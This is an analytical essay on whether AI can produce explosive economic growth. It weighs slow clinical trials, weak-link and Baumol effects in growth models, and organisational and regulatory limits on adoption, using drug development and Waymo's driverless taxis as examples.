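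Experiments in the physical world usually take longer. Cells need time to divide, and somebody has to make the parts for a new instrument, assemble them and calibrate it. Amodei's list of limits on intelligence began with delays like these. Clinical trials are even slower, because researchers have to recruit patients, give them the drug and wait to see its effects.

Money can shorten some trials by paying for more patients. Suppose 2% of patients have a heart attack each year and researchers need to observe 400 heart attacks to tell whether a drug prevents them. This takes two years with 10,000 patients, but only six months with 40,000. The Covid-19 vaccine trials were faster partly because they recruited very large groups. But if a drug damages the liver only after five years of use, a six-month trial will miss it no matter how many people take part.

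To illustrate the effect on a whole drug programme with round numbers, suppose a drug takes 4 years to discover and another 8 years to get through trials and review.

| Change | Discovery | Trials and review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years |
| Trials and review twice as fast | 4 years | 4 years | 8 years |
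| Both | 0.4 years | 4 years | 4.4 years |

Making trials and review twice as fast would save slightly more time than making discovery ten times faster. Even if AI found the drug instantly, patients would still wait 8 years for trials and review. To be ten times faster overall, the process would have to take 1.2 years. Even with discovery ten times faster, that would leave less than 10 months for trials and review.

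The real split between discovery and trials is probably less favourable to AI. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, put the average time from the first human trial to approval at 10.5 years in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021). Adding 4 years for discovery brings the total to 14.5 years, and making discovery ten times faster would cut that to 10.9.

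These figures show how long one drug takes, but economic growth also depends on how many drugs arrive each year. If AI found ten times as many good drugs and hospitals could run ten times as many trials, patients would see little change for years and then get ten times as many new medicines. Long trials would delay the boom without making it smaller. They slow progress more when researchers need the results of one trial to design the next drug.

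Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe research as four stages: asking questions, generating ideas, designing possible solutions and testing them. Their equation multiplies the productivity of the four stages, so designs that are twice as good double the output of science even if testing doesn't improve. This makes sense for the number of discoveries, because better designs mean fewer wasted tests. But the time each discovery takes is the sum of the times spent on each stage.

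### What AI has changed in drug development

AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and a chemist who knows it can look for molecules that fit the protein. AlphaFold therefore removed a bottleneck early in drug discovery.

Predicting protein shapes left most of the later steps in drug development in place. Researchers can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking it would help patients, or whether a molecule that blocks it would cause harm elsewhere in the body. Agrawal and colleagues quote DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as saying that designing a drug takes 10 years on average and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. That is plausible for designing the molecule, but testing it in people usually takes up a large part of those 10 years.

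The first trial results fit this picture. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, counted the trials of these drugs completed by the end of 2023. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded, compared with about half of all drugs in the industry group's figures. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works in patients, 4 of 10 did, which is close to the usual rate, though ten drugs are too few to show much. AI may have become good at designing safe molecules without becoming much better at choosing which proteins to target.

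Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a more direct test because AI from the company Insilico Medicine helped find both the target and the molecule. In *A Generative AI-Discovered TNIK Inhibitor for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 patients either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on the placebo lost about 20. The result is encouraging, but only 18 patients took that dose. Showing that the drug slows the disease over several years will take a larger and longer trial.

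A dispute from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate an AI's contribution from earlier laboratory work. Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group is right, Claude may still have made a useful contribution, but the discovery is poor evidence that AI can replace years of experiments, because Claude started with the group's results.

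### Can AI do with fewer or faster experiments?

Optimists have three main replies. AI could choose better experiments, replace some of them with simulations or run them in robotic laboratories.

Choosing better drugs to test could save a lot of time in medicine, because most drugs fail. Only about 8% of the drugs that enter human trials win approval, according to the Biotechnology Innovation Organization. If AI could double that share, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if no trial got shorter. The phase 2 results so far don't show an improvement of that size.

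Fields where tests are cheap provide better evidence. Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Science in the Age of Algorithms*, describe an algorithm that looks for simple cases in which a theory's predictions conflict with patterns in the data. They applied it to a standard economic theory of how people choose between gambles. The algorithm rediscovered well-known violations of the theory and proposed new ones. In experiments with real payments, people violated the theory in the new cases about as often as in the well-known ones. An algorithm can therefore pick out experiments worth doing, at least when it has plenty of data and a precise theory to test.

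AI systems are also making better decisions about AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Better decisions would avoid some failed experiments, but a researcher who is right somewhat more often still has to run most of them.

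Simulation works best when scientists know the rules at the scale they care about. Mullainathan and Rambachan call mathematics a "closed" science because a few fixed rules determine every answer. They call chemistry, biology and medicine "patchwork sciences", in which researchers use many partial theories and rely on experience to choose between them. Quantum mechanics describes molecules completely in principle, but chemists use rules of thumb about how bonds break and form, rather than its basic equation, to predict what a reaction will produce. Doctors likewise treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with combinations of treatments that have worked in practice.

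Even so, a simulation can be useful without covering a whole patient. Chemists at the companies Schrödinger and Nimbus used physics simulations to help design zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. Its owner, Takeda, announced in December 2025 that the drug had met its main goals in two large phase 3 trials, usually the last stage before a company applies for approval. The simulations helped chemists decide which molecules to make, but Takeda still had to run the trials. AlphaFold also depended on experiments, because it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about five decades. Many other questions in biology have no comparable dataset.

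Robotic laboratories could collect such data faster and work through the night. *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) described A-Lab, in Berkeley, California, where software chooses recipes and robots mix, heat and analyse powders. It reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 new target materials in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman and colleagues, 2024) checked the results and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. It found that the automated analysis had often misidentified what the robots had made, and that many of the supposedly new materials were probably versions of known ones.

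A-Lab did show that robots can carry out many experiments quickly with little human help. Better software may correct the errors in its analysis. In biology, robots can save the time people spend moving samples and preparing tests, and they can look after hundreds of cell cultures at once. But if a culture needs three weeks to grow, an experiment that depends on its result has to wait three weeks.

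## How tasks AI cannot do limit total output

Weak links, such as tasks AI cannot do, hold up an economy in the same way that a slow cell culture holds up an experiment. Growth economists have a model that quantifies this effect. Sceptics use it to argue that AI will change growth slowly, but very similar models produce explosive growth under other assumptions.

### The weak-link model

The economist Michael Kremer developed an early version of the model partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, according to Conversable Economist. Cold weather had made the shuttle's rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle, and its other parts couldn't make up for that, however good they were. Jones uses the same logic to warn that AI has to strengthen nearly every link in a chain before output rises much, while someone using AI to hack the financial system has to break only one.

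Most of the economy is more forgiving than a rocket, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks measures how forgiving it is. Let x be the amount of a task the economy gets done, relative to today, and let s be that task's share of today's total costs. Output relative to today is then

output = (s₁x₁^r + s₂x₂^r + …)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity. When σ is below 1, r is negative. A task that becomes abundant then contributes almost nothing to the sum, and the scarce tasks determine the result. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes

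output = 1 / (s₁/x₁ + s₂/x₂ + …)

This is a weighted harmonic mean, the kind of average that gives a car's speed over a whole journey. If a car covers half the distance at 50 km/h and the other half instantly, its average speed is only 100 km/h, because the slow half takes the same time however fast the other half is.

Now suppose AI does half of all tasks for free and in unlimited quantity. Their terms in the sum shrink to zero, and output is 1/0.5, or twice today's. The table shows the results for larger shares, along with the annual growth if the change took 10 or 50 years.

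| Share of tasks (by cost) that become free | Output relative to today | Annual growth over 10 years | Annual growth over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 10 times | 26% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 100 times | 58% | 9.6% |

The tasks that AI can't do limit total output, but how fast the economy approaches that limit depends on how quickly AI takes over the other tasks. Someone who believes that a tenth of all work will always be beyond AI can consistently expect either a decade of nearly explosive growth or half a century of growth only somewhat faster than today's.

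The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. If σ is 0.3 instead of 0.5, making 90% of tasks free multiplies output by only 2.7, and making 99% free multiplies it by about 7.

The formula also leaves out workers who change jobs. In an economy that used only labour, making half the tasks free would let twice as many people do the other half. With σ at 0.5, output would then quadruple instead of doubling. The size of this extra gain depends on how well workers can do the remaining jobs, such as accountants retraining as electricians.

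Jones applies the model to AI. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer, according to his slides from May 2026. In his essay, he estimates the gain from automating all cognitive labour at 19%.

Jones and Tonetti derive a figure like this from workers' share of GDP, which is about two-thirds. They suppose that half of that share pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. The tasks that become free therefore account for a third of the economy's costs. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives 1.5 to the power of 0.43, or 1.19.

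The 19% is a one-time increase in the level of output, and it would be larger if the displaced office workers did other productive work. If they all took manual jobs and did them as well as existing manual workers, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. The result depends even more on the elasticity, σ. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5, which gave a gain of 50% from free cognitive labour, but with σ at 0.75, output would more than triple.

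Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly, so Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. These mostly put the elasticity between machines and workers at 0.3 to 0.7. The estimates partly reflect firms automating more tasks when wages rise, so the elasticity between a fixed set of tasks should be lower still. Evidence from computers also suggests an elasticity below 1. Chips have improved enormously since 2000, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0%. If the elasticity between tasks were above 1, cheaper computing would have tended to raise that share.

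### The Baumol effect

The fall in the computer share is one side of the *Baumol effect*, named after the economist William Baumol. When some work becomes much cheaper and other work doesn't, spending shifts towards the work that doesn't. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Mozart's day, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in occupations where machines have made workers more productive. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

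The effect slows growth even when technology keeps improving at the same rate. Suppose two tasks each account for half of all costs, σ is 0.5, and productivity rises 10% a year in one task but stays constant in the other. Output grows nearly 5% a year at first. By the time the improving task has become ten times as productive, its share of costs has fallen from 50% to 9%, and output grows less than 1% a year.

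Work that machines can't do also becomes more valuable. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said medicine should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more. Radiologists do several kinds of work besides reading scans, and faster scan reading makes their other work more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

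An economy can escape the Baumol effect as long as it keeps automating new tasks. Each newly automated task raises the share of spending that goes to machines, while falling machine prices lower it. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed that these two effects can offset each other and keep growth steady, even though automation is far from complete.

In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy used a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which growth can stay modest even when machines do almost all tasks, if the few that remain are essential and hard to improve. Growth can also become explosive in the model if AI fully automates both the production of goods and the search for ideas. An economy with 99% of its tasks automated may therefore grow very differently from one with all of them automated, although the two would look much alike at first.

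### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly machines have taken over tasks so far and use the result to simulate the future. In their model, a firm gives each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. It switches to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. They suggest that a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices than a graduate was in 1950.

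They estimate that machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) would not have happened. The tasks still done by people would have been weak links, limiting the gains from better machines. This is good evidence that giving machines new tasks matters more for growth than improving them at old ones.

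The measurement behind these estimates is fragile, however. No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines did in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks and judge when machines took them over. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation had proceeded at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti had warned in the January draft that this measurement was the weakest part of their results.

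The simulations of future growth add an idea production function to the model. Part of output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. Growth therefore accelerates, but very slowly at first. In the January draft, output per person is 4% above its earlier trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. In the March draft, which uses the lower elasticity of 0.3, output per person is 13% above trend in 2060, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.

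Jones and Tonetti consider three long-run outcomes:

- People must always do about 3% of tasks. Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work.
- The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the March draft, growth climbs over a very long period towards 19% a year.
- Machines take over every task. Growth explodes, but not until after 2100.

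The three paths are almost identical for the first 75 years. If automation continues at its historical pace, knowing whether some jobs will always need a human would therefore tell us little about growth this century.

Whether growth eventually explodes in the middle case depends on the strength of the loop between automation and ideas. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for it:

feedback = (human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / output growth

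Growth explodes if the feedback is above 1 and settles at a constant rate if it is below 1. The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. It is about 1.7% for American business overall, and with human improvement at 0.5% and output growth at 3%, the formula gives a feedback just under 1. The January draft put the feedback at 1.4, so the middle case changed from an eventual explosion in that draft to steady 19% growth in the next. The simulation's long-run results are therefore unreliable, but the forecast for the next few decades hardly changed.

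The forecast changes much more if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which makes the feedback about 2. In the March draft, growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. In a later version that Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13%. It does so by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about one of his talks.

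The computer-industry case is a thought experiment, not a forecast. In the March version, growth starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, because the whole economy is assumed to behave like chipmaking already. Weak links delay the explosion by some 40 years but do not prevent it. Both this case and the slow case use the same low elasticity, but machines improve at different speeds, which is why growth in 2040 is about 10% in the computer-industry case and little more than 2% in the slow case.

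### Models with explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the most systematic case for explosive growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They use the usual 30% threshold but compare output with its highest level in any earlier year, so that recovery from a disaster doesn't count. All three of their arguments for explosive growth assume that AI can flexibly replace human workers, so that investors can expand the workforce by paying for more AI.

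The first argument concerns returns to scale. If every factory, machine and AI worker doubled while ideas stayed the same, output would grow by a factor of 2^β, where β measures the returns to these inputs. A perfect copy of the economy would double output, giving a β of 1. The extra output also pays for research, which raises productivity further. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimates of how quickly ideas become harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that research adds about 0.32 to the returns. Growth keeps accelerating if the total is greater than 1, so β only has to exceed 0.68.

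Their second argument doesn't require new ideas. Suppose technology is frozen, and the economy saves a fraction *s* of its income and invests it in AI workers and ordinary capital. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if building one AI worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7). They estimate this cost at about $15,000 by multiplying a common guess at how much computing the human brain does by the price of AI hardware. At that price, a savings rate of 20% is enough, and many Western countries have saved that much.

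This calculation is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain. If each AI worker cost $50,000, the required savings rate would rise to 46%. It also assumes that AI workers and other capital lose far less than 30% of their value each year. If chips wear out or become obsolete within five years, a substantial part of investment goes to replacing them, and the economy has to save more to grow at the same rate.

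On the third argument, Erdil and Besiroglu point out that automating a large share of tasks within a short period could produce explosive growth, even if the surge was temporary. The ten-year column of the table above shows this case. A ceiling on output doesn't rule out this possibility unless the ceiling is low.

They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but they warn against confidence in that number. Their models describe economies unlike any economists have observed, and land, energy and other inputs that are hard to expand quickly might hold output back. They also take seriously the possibility that governments will restrict AI.

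Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, *GATE* (2025), adds detail about how AI develops. Investment buys chips and better algorithms, these let AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho, who worked on GATE, say they were surprised that world growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do about 50 to 70% of them.

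GATE does include weak links, but its default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61, compared with Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. In the simple formula, making 90% of tasks free would multiply output by about 35 at GATE's elasticity and by 2.7 at theirs. GATE also lets people move into the tasks AI hasn't reached, which helps explain why automating 30% of tasks can be enough. In a rough calculation for an economy that uses only labour, making those tasks free and moving everyone to the rest would raise output about 2.5-fold. If that took five years, growth would be 20% a year.

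Potlogea and Ho then added three assumptions that should slow growth in the model: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt how far automation can go, and workers who lose a task cannot move to another. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth becomes explosive only around the point where AI can do every task. These tests show that the acceleration does not depend on one convenient assumption.

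The model also matches actual AI investment badly. By default it has the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, when the largest announced commitments were around $500 billion. It predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They think the investment gap is some evidence that the world is spending too little on AI, because workers earn about $50 trillion a year and AI that could do all their work would be enormously valuable. But investors may also know about obstacles that the model doesn't explicitly include, such as the slow spread of new technology between firms and the need for robots to do manual work.

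Some AI researchers argue that GATE understates growth because it excludes runaway software improvement and general productivity growth. Potlogea and Ho conclude that neither confident sceptics of explosive growth nor confident believers in it have good grounds for their certainty. They find the sceptics, who dominate the economics profession, increasingly hard to understand.

### Could AI target the remaining tasks?

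In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines in general. Coey objects that companies would aim their research at the weak links, because improving those would be most profitable. In the earlier two-task example, once the first task has become ten times as productive, doubling its productivity again raises output by only 5%, whereas doubling the productivity of the neglected task raises it by 83%. Jones agrees that improving weak links earns high returns.

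This objection has force, but as Clancy told Besiroglu, rising wages have long given firms a reason to automate. The slow automation of nursing and building in the historical data already reflects whatever effort inventors made. Directed research would speed up growth beyond Jones and Tonetti's forecast only if AI made such efforts more successful or much more numerous. Self-driving cars show how long even a valuable, well-funded target can take to automate. Jones notes that more than 20 years have passed since driverless cars raced in a 2005 competition held by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

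Coey's other main proposal is to add digital workers to the model as a separate input whose stock grows through investment. Slow growth in the human workforce would then matter less. But calling AI "labour" instead of "capital" doesn't by itself change the result, because machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already replace people completely at any task they do well enough, and firms can already buy more of them.

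Jones and Tonetti give each task its own level of difficulty for machines, which they fit to the record of past automation. In their model, machines therefore take over tasks one after another, with a long tail of hard ones at the end. A combine harvester replaces dozens of farm workers but cannot learn electrical work. A single AI that could learn almost any job, as people do, would reach many tasks at nearly the same time, and the past record would be a poor guide to how long the tail lasts.

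AI is already starting to resemble a digital worker in some computer work, and Coey cites software engineering as an example. Its prospects in physical work are less certain. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep several kinds of work for at least a few decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient at night and rewiring an old building. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects robots to do the economically important ones better than people by about 2030, and economic growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. He argues that robot software can now learn well enough and that what remains is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. He attributes nearly all of his disagreement with Jones to their different expectations for robots.

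He is probably right about the source of the disagreement, but his argument for the date is weak. He extends a trend in computer tasks to manual ones, where progress also depends on motors, sensors and durable hands. Getting a robot to fold a shirt in a laboratory is much easier than producing millions of robots that can work safely in strangers' homes.

Coey acknowledges that suggesting additions to a model is much easier than building a better one. Some of his suggestions might have opposing effects. For example, he proposes that people and machines could do a task together, so better AI would make a nurse more productive without replacing her. This would relieve weak links earlier, but growth could still depend on the number of nurses.

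### Inputs that nobody can multiply

Even if AI and robots did every task, some inputs, such as land, would not grow with investment. Bayesian Investor expects weak links after 2030 to involve energy rather than human labour, and claims that the elasticity will then stop mattering. That goes too far, because the elasticity still determines how much a shortage of energy holds back everything else. But a shortage of energy would be easier to relieve than a shortage of labour, because investors can build power stations much faster than they can enlarge the human population.

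In Erdil and Besiroglu's first argument, if β has to exceed only 0.68, growth would still accelerate even if inputs that nobody can expand accounted for almost a third of the returns to scale. But their equation keeps β constant as the economy expands. With an elasticity below 1, the scarce input would take up a growing share of costs, β would fall, and growth would eventually slow.

They complain that people who argue from physical limits rarely say how much growth those limits allow. The weak-link formula gives a rough answer. Suppose land and other fixed inputs account for 5% of costs today and everything else becomes unlimited. With σ at 0.5, output can rise to 20 times its current level, which would take 11 years at 30% growth a year. With σ at 0.3, the limit is about 3.6 times the current level, which would take five years at the same rate. Growth would slow well before output reached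 the limit, so the explosive period would be shorter, unless AI found ways to produce more with less land.

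## How organisations and regulators slow adoption

A technology can go unused for years even when everything it needs is readily available. An essay in The Gradient points out that the London Underground could have replaced some or all of its train drivers decades ago, but still employs them at close to twice the national median wage. The essay adds that regulation and complex physical work could limit what AI achieves in housing, energy, transport and health care, which together make up more than a third of American GDP.

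### Four stages of adoption

Kevin Bryan thinks the main limit on AI's value is the difficulty of fitting it into organisations. On Justified Posteriors, he described four stages that he believes every new technology goes through:

1. A person does an existing task faster, such as a programmer who writes code with AI.
2. An organisation does an existing task with the new tool.
3. An organisation takes on a new task that the tool has made worthwhile.
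4. A new task also requires outsiders, such as suppliers or regulators, to change what they do.

Each stage needs more people to cooperate than the last. A programmer can often start using a chatbot without asking anyone, but a company that wants a whole department to rely on it may have to change its budgets, security rules and job descriptions. Bryan's examples of the fourth stage include shipping containers. A shipping line gains little from them until ports buy suitable cranes and until trains and lorries can carry the same containers.

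Electricity shows how long the middle stages can take. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station began supplying part of Manhattan in 1882. At first, many factory owners just replaced their steam engine with a large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. The economic historian Paul David found that electrification did little for American manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

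AI has gone through the first stage unusually fast, and most people who work at a computer have tried it. Firms have moved more slowly. The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Large companies are further ahead. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profit is an imperfect measure because competition can lead firms to pass the gains on to customers, but a widespread reorganisation of work would probably have raised that share.

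By late 2026, AI had largely completed the first stage in office work, and many large firms were in the second. The third had hardly begun. Bryan said he had not come across any large, established organisation that had reached it for anything important. AI companies may be an exception, since they have rebuilt much of their research around AI.

### Do more ideas bring more growth?

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, argues that the slow spread of ideas between firms may matter more than a shortage of ideas. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth was weak. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to ideas becoming harder to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* relies on newer research by the economist Teresa Fort and colleagues, who studied American firms' research spending, patents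 and growth over more than four decades.

Fort and her colleagues found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and that an idea helps a firm grow about as much as before. Growth fell because something else slowed all firms, whether or not they had new ideas. EIG suggests several possible causes: ideas may spread more slowly from the most productive firms to the rest, the workforce is growing more slowly, and large companies may use political connections to hold back competitors.

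If this is right, millions of AI researchers would not remove the main obstacle to growth, but that doesn't mean they would achieve little. If a common drag takes one percentage point off every firm's growth, it takes off the same point whether a firm has one new idea or ten. If each idea still helps as much as before, many more ideas should raise growth, and EIG accepts that they might. The finding also supports the optimists' case in one way, because the feedback from AI to new ideas is stronger if ideas are not getting harder to find.

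The evidence has two weaknesses. A patent count doesn't show how important each idea is, and a firm can grow by taking customers from its competitors, which adds little to the economy as a whole.

### What delayed the Covid-19 vaccine?

Bryan's boldest example of slow adoption is the Covid-19 vaccine. He says it existed in January 2020 and blames government for the whole delay that followed. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, and the American company Moderna and government researchers settled on a vaccine design two days later.

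| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Making the first doses, testing them and getting permission for a human trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early human trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Main trial, with 30,000 people | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| Official review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

The official review took 18 of the 340 days, or about 5%, while human trials took about three-quarters. Manufacturing added little time because Moderna expanded production during the trials. The United States government helped by agreeing in August to buy 100 million doses, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

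Bryan could reply that governments also decide how much testing a vaccine needs. The American regulator wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose, which probably added some weeks. Researchers could have deliberately exposed vaccinated volunteers to the virus instead of waiting for them to catch it. This might have saved months, at some risk to the volunteers, but no country ran such a trial in 2020.

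However, people could say "we had the vaccine" only in hindsight. The German company CureVac also designed a vaccine early in 2020, using the same general technology as Moderna. Its main trial found in 2021 that the vaccine prevented only about 48% of cases, compared with 94% for Moderna's. In January 2020 nobody could have known which of the two to give to billions of people. Governments could have shortened the wait, but most of that time went on testing whether the vaccine worked.

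Delays continued after regulators authorised the first two Covid-19 vaccines. By 30 December 2020, the United States had distributed about 12.4 million doses, but health workers had given only about 2.8 million of them. States, hospitals and pharmacies still had to arrange staff and appointments and decide who should go first.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are Bryan's main example of the fourth stage. He asks why, if new technology spreads so easily, people could ride in a driverless car ten years ago but still can't in Toronto, where he lives. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, gave a blind man a ride alone through Austin in October 2015. Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020. Arizona's government had welcomed such cars since 2015, so the technology, not regulators, caused most of that five-year wait.

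Waymo's robotaxi service grew fast once the technology worked well enough. It went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Waymo began 2026 in six metropolitan areas, including Los Angeles, Miami and Atlanta, and aimed for a million rides a week by the end of the year, the Star Tribune reported. In September it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. By November the total was 15.

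Where Waymo can operate depends heavily on the law. Driverless cars were legal in about half the country in late 2025 (Axios, *The potential roadblocks to Waymo's national rollout*, 2025). In California, which let Waymo in early, the company provided about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026 (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

A law can keep out a service that already works elsewhere, as happened in New York. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow driverless taxi services outside New York City, according to Bloomberg's *New York's Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). Labour unions, safety campaigners and a drivers' group backed by Uber had opposed it, according to Streetsblog's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*. Five days after the withdrawal,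 Waymo began driverless rides in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio.

Waymo had hoped to carry passengers in Washington, D.C., in 2026 and had tested cars there with human drivers for more than two years. On 12 November a council committee killed a bill that would have allowed driverless taxis by 2028, according to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs* reports that the vote was 3–3. The bill's sponsor had already offered large concessions, including a limit of 200 cars per company and collective bargaining rights for Uber and Lyft drivers.

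The technology itself caused other delays in 2026. In May Waymo paused service in Texas and Georgia because its cars were driving into flooded streets. It also stopped using freeways that month because its cars kept failing to recognise construction zones. It returned to freeways in July, but in November three of its cars entered a closed construction area near San Francisco. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban came after Waymo's fixes had failed, so it is poor evidence that regulators hold back technology that is ready.

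Bryan expects special rules for driverless cars to last. He predicts that in 2035 all of the world's 500 largest cities will regulate the safety of driverless cars differently from that of human drivers, and he wouldn't be surprised if ten or more ban them. From July 2028, one such rule in California will let authorities penalise companies whose cars block emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Some special treatment is reasonable, because one software fault can affect every car in a fleet at once.

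### Can large benefits or competition overcome the rules?

One reply to Bryan is that people will insist on a technology if its benefits are obvious. Uber entered many cities illegally and won so many customers that politicians had to accept it. The case for driverless taxis seems strong too. Ibrahim cites Insurance Institute for Highway Safety research that found Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The committee in Washington heard this kind of evidence, but members who voted against the bill worried about jobs and about rushing an unfinished technology.

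The difference may be that Uber could gain many customers before it had permission, which is much harder for a company whose cars are illegal without a driver. Many people who would benefit from driverless taxis have never used one, while taxi drivers already know what they could lose. A policy researcher quoted by Ibrahim compares the problem to new infrastructure, which people nearby often oppose before its future users know they will benefit.

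AI Frontiers argues that AI could also help companies deal with rules faster. But AI can help their opponents too. The Gradient points out that an opponent of a planning application can use AI to produce a well-written 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which an official then has to answer.

Another reply is that governments could create special zones where AI is allowed to do almost any work. If the zones grew much faster than their neighbours, other places would have to copy them or fall behind. If a zone with 1% of world output grew 30% a year while everywhere else grew 3%, world growth would at first rise only to about 3.3%. But after about 20 years the zone would produce half of the world's output, and world growth would be over 16% a year.

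China's experience makes this more plausible. Shenzhen became a special economic zone in 1980 and grew about 20% a year for the next four decades, according to official figures, while the rest of the country adopted many of the same reforms. But Shenzhen had foreign technology to copy, workers from other provinces and customers abroad. An AI zone would need materials and machines from outside too, and other governments could refuse to sell them.

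Competition between firms can also force change. Bryan says companies reorganise faster when their survival is at stake, as steelmakers did when small, low-cost mills entered the market. He thinks established firms would otherwise change slowly, because managers don't want to sack their colleagues. He suspects that if the video-rental chain Blockbuster had bought Netflix, experts in choosing shop locations would have run it and streaming would have arrived later. City councils don't face the same pressure, because a new company can't replace them.

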